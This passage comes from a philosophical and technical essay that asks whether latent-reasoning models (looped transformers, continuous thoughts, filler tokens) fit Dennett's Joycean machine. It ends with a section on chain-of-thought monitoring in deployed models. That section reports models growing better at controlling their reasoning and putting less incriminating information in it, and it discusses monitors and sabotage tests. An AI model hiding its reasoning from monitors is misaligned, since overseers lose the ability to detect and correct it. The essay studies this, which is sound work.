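| Loops | Yes, if the model uses them | Perhaps a learned routine, not the loop | No | From text, in language models | Feedback, but inside the network |
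| Continuous thoughts | Possible, but seldom shown | Perhaps a learned routine, not the loop | No | Usually from written solutions | Yes, through a private vector |

Filler tokens such as dots fit the Joycean analogy least. They let a model recall two facts in parallel, and the model feeds nothing from its top layer back to the bottom one.

Loops and continuous thoughts do feed results back into later computation. Dennett's talker uses speech to link two brain circuits that have no direct connection, and a transformer has a similar gap between its upper layers and the lower layers at later positions. Either a written word or a vector can carry information across that gap, so in this respect a continuous thought does the same job as talking to oneself.

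But Dennett's talker discovers by accident that asking a question aloud can pass information between two brain circuits that aren't connected. Engineers built the connection into looped and continuous-thought models, so these models are more like someone who has grown a nerve between the two circuits and doesn't need to ask aloud. In this respect, a looped model is more like an ordinary computer than like the talker.

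Continuous thoughts are a harder case because they return through the model's input. People hear their own voices with the same ears they use for everyone else's, and written tokens are similar, since "340" enters a model in the same form whether the user or the model wrote it. But users never send Coconut hidden states, so the model has to learn a code that it uses only to pass information to itself.

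A vector can also hold several candidates at once, which fits poorly with the idea of a single stream. The graph-searching model takes its steps in order, but it holds several paths in superposition and promotes no single node until it answers. Other models may behave more like Dennett's account. An abstract on the research site ScienceToStartup describes a model that reasons in hidden states about multiple-choice questions. It first spreads probability over the candidates, then tentatively commits to a front-runner. This looks like competition followed by promotion, but the candidates are all answers to one question, while Dennett's drafts are the successive contents of a train of thought.

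The dots fit one part of Dennett's account surprisingly well. Dennett thought that people discover some of their mental habits by chance, and apparently nobody trained DeepSeek V3 or Claude Opus 4.5 to use the dots. But people find such habits by trying things out, whereas these models gained the ability as a by-product of training for something else.

### Written reasoning as a teacher

The best argument for keeping the analogy is that models usually learn continuous thoughts from written reasoning. Coconut's training removes written steps a few at a time, and CODI trains the model to reach the state it would have reached after writing a solution. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole field as having begun as an attempt to internalise the chain of thought. On this view, language installed the habit of reasoning in steps, and the model then continues it without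 words, as a child who learns to add by counting aloud later counts silently.

The 64 abstract tokens that Ramji and colleagues taught to language models fit Dennett's story about the child and the stove even better. The tokens have no meaning for the model at first, much as the child repeats "Hot!" before knowing what it means. They become useful through training on written solutions, which the researchers then remove.

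However, a child who stops counting aloud to add seven and five might be counting silently or might remember that the answer is twelve. Only silent counting still uses the serial machine. Some training deliberately aims for something closer to remembering. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method from 2024 that teaches a model to do in one forward pass what had taken several written steps, without any continuous thoughts.

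Coconut barely depends on its continuous thoughts when solving the ProsQA logic puzzles. Through training on written reasoning, it seems to have learned, perhaps by accident, to answer them without going through the steps. The comparison with silent counting is more plausible for school mathematics, where removing the thoughts lowers its accuracy, though even there the thoughts might not follow the written steps one by one.

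Human inner speech also stays closer to spoken language than continuous thoughts need to. Buckner describes inner speech as a simulation of the sound of speech, which can serve many of the same functions as speech because it has many of the same associations. Someone counting silently still goes through "eight, nine, ten", whereas Coconut's vectors need not represent the steps they replace.

### Learning without written steps

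If language has to install the habit, models trained without written reasoning to copy should fail to acquire it. The most direct evidence on continuous thoughts fits this prediction. Without its curriculum of written steps, Coconut did slightly worse on school mathematics than a model trained to answer immediately. But this was one training method on a very small model, so the failure might reflect the difficulty of training a model this way.

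Reinforcement learning could be a better test because it needs only a score for each answer, not a written solution. The attempts in earlier sections had little success. Qwen3-235B did not learn to store results in its choice of filler, and the chess model did not come to depend on the content of its thoughts. Reinforcement learning did improve the abstract-token model, but only after written solutions had made the tokens useful.

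Ramji and colleagues hoped that a new vocabulary would let a model explore ways of reasoning that its written examples don't contain. They also cite Butt and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train soft tokens, which are mixtures of word vectors. Even if a model learns to use these mixtures without written solutions, it has already learned the words in them from language.

Looped models are better counterexamples. Huginn and Ouro learned by predicting text, with no written steps specifying what to compute on each loop. Their training text presumably contained plenty of human reasoning, so language could still have shaped their computation. But small looped transformers have learned to compose long lists of permutations without words or written steps. A network can therefore learn to use repeated computation without language, at least on a narrow task. The small models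 may have combined many permutations in parallel, though, so their success doesn't show that they learned a step-by-step routine.

A newer design could extend this test to ordinary language. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Yifan Zhang (2026) proposes a model in which an encoder processes the text and stores information from it, while a decoder passes its final hidden state from each token to the next, in both the prompt and the answer. After *t* tokens, the longest chain of serial computation through a decoder with *L* layers is *tL* layers, or 40,000 for a 40-layer decoder after 1,000 tokens.

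This model would write words and carry a wordless state forward at the same time, using the same feedback to read a question and to work on it. In principle, it could learn wordless steps from ordinary text prediction or from rewards, without first imitating written solutions that are later removed. Zhang cautions that gains in reasoning have yet to be shown.

The hardest test would be a model that learned to reason about many subjects without any language in its training. No model discussed here has done that. The small ones that learned without language handle only one kind of problem, and Rothschild argues that broad reasoning in AI depends on extensive training on language. So the evidence rules out a general need for written steps, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to reason broadly without language.

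### What disappears with the words

The case against the analogy is that a wordless machine no longer thinks in a medium that anyone else uses. Sheffield and colleagues explain that words in a chain of thought tend to keep their ordinary meanings because a model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it does this best by using words roughly as people do.

Later training can change how a model uses its words, but it cannot adjust a word by small amounts as it can a vector. Training normally relies on backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error. This calculation stops at each sampled word in ordinary written reasoning, but in Coconut it continues back through the continuous thoughts. Training can therefore shape each vector to suit the next pass, but nothing in the process favours vectors that a person could interpret.

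Machines can still use vectors as a shared medium. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which models send each other vectors directly, which avoids having to turn them into words and back. But people need a translator to take part, so vectors are shared in a much narrower sense than English is.

Wordless habits also spread less easily. In Dennett's account, people pick up many habits of thought ready-made from others. Someone who finds a good way to do long division, for example, can explain it in a few sentences. Developers can likewise train one model on another's written reasoning. To pass on a trick that exists only in a model's hidden states, they would have to copy the model's weights or train another model to match its states or behaviour. A culture of such habits could develop among machines, but people could not learn them by reading.

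Finally, people who think in words can usually repeat what they have just thought, whereas a model with continuous thoughts would have to translate them into words. The translation can be fluent but wrong, as when a decoder changed metres to miles.

This last difference is smaller than it seems. A chain of thought gives the model something to report, but it can misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. The maze-solving models, for example, often found the correct path after writing a trace that belonged to a different maze.

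### Keeping "serial virtual machine" and dropping "Joycean"

These losses mostly concern what a thinker shares with others. They count against calling the machine Joycean, but not against calling it serial or virtual. A natural compromise is to say that a model reasoning in vectors runs a serial virtual machine that isn't Joycean.

I think Dennett's Joycean machine is the best description of what a model that computes serially without words could be, but it overstates what most existing models do. The most promising candidate is the looped block that solved problems with more hops than any in its training data. Continuous-thought models would be stronger candidates if they passed the swap test described earlier.

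"Joycean" could still describe where a machine came from. An adult who learned long division through words may still be able to do it after losing most of those words to aphasia. If Dennett was right about how people acquire such routines, it would be odd to say that this person had lost the machine. A model that learned its vectors from written solutions would be Joycean in the same historical sense, provided the vectors still carry out the routine. A looped model that learned permutations without language would not be Joycean in this sense.

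The difference would also matter for consciousness if one accepted Dennett's 1991 theory. On that theory, the Joycean machine differs from an ordinary computer in that it perceives itself with much of the machinery it uses to perceive the world. A model that rereads its own words comes closest to this. Continuous thoughts meet the condition at most in part, and there is little reason to think that loops inside the network meet it at all. Dennett's later image of "fame in the brain" puts more weight on how widely something influences the rest of the system, and a vector could have that influence without becoming a word.

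### What deployed models do

OpenAI's own documents from 2026 indicate that its leading models still rely on written reasoning for much of what they do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that a lot of a model's capability comes from a verbalised reasoning process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes tests of the model's chain of thought and plans to keep monitoring it.

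If Pachocki is right that Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra cannot run a very long chain of steps between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that a standard transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text once a task requires enough sequential steps.

Models can, however, complete some short tasks without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing this way. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A task that takes a person three minutes may take a model fewer dependent steps, because the model may recall what the person has to work out. But even models that can write evidently do a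 good deal of reasoning without text.

Developers value readable reasoning mainly because they can check it for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Pachocki argues that if training rewards only the outcome and leaves the chain of thought alone, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI therefore hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, partly to protect it from pressure to look good. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check both the model's reasoning and its actions and can stop unauthorised activity automatically. Readable reasoning also has commercial value, as *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.)

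The same article gives two practical reasons why text might persist. A model that already reasons well in language may need a lot of training before another method works better, and feedback through vectors makes it harder to train on many positions in parallel. But the article also notes that a model loses a lot of information when it has to turn its state into text.

Text has already become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. It saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in a code within ordinary text. Pachocki says text is generally becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything.

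At least one company has released a model that combines both kinds of reasoning and published tests of the combination. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 26.4 billion parameters that runs its middle layers three times for every token and also writes a chain of thought. The company tested looping on a research model with an adjustable number of loops. Without a chain of thought, the research model's time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training.

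With more loops, the research model showed no upward trend on tests of sabotage, and its chains of thought became shorter but stayed legible. The legibility fits machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's point that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model does more computation before each word, so it may need fewer words, and a larger ordinary model can have the same advantage. In Dennett's terms, the machine still talks but does more between words.

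OpenAI says that preserving its ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal, but none of its three documents rules out latent reasoning in future models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies for regular, externally verified reports on how much their architectures affect monitorability.

Any promise to avoid latent reasoning would depend on how the term is defined. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* contrasts a definition that covers any feedback that bypasses language with one that applies only when the number of hidden serial steps passes some threshold. Inkling 2 Mini feeds vectors back through its middle layers, so it could count under the first definition, but with only three passes per token it might well fall below the threshold in the second.
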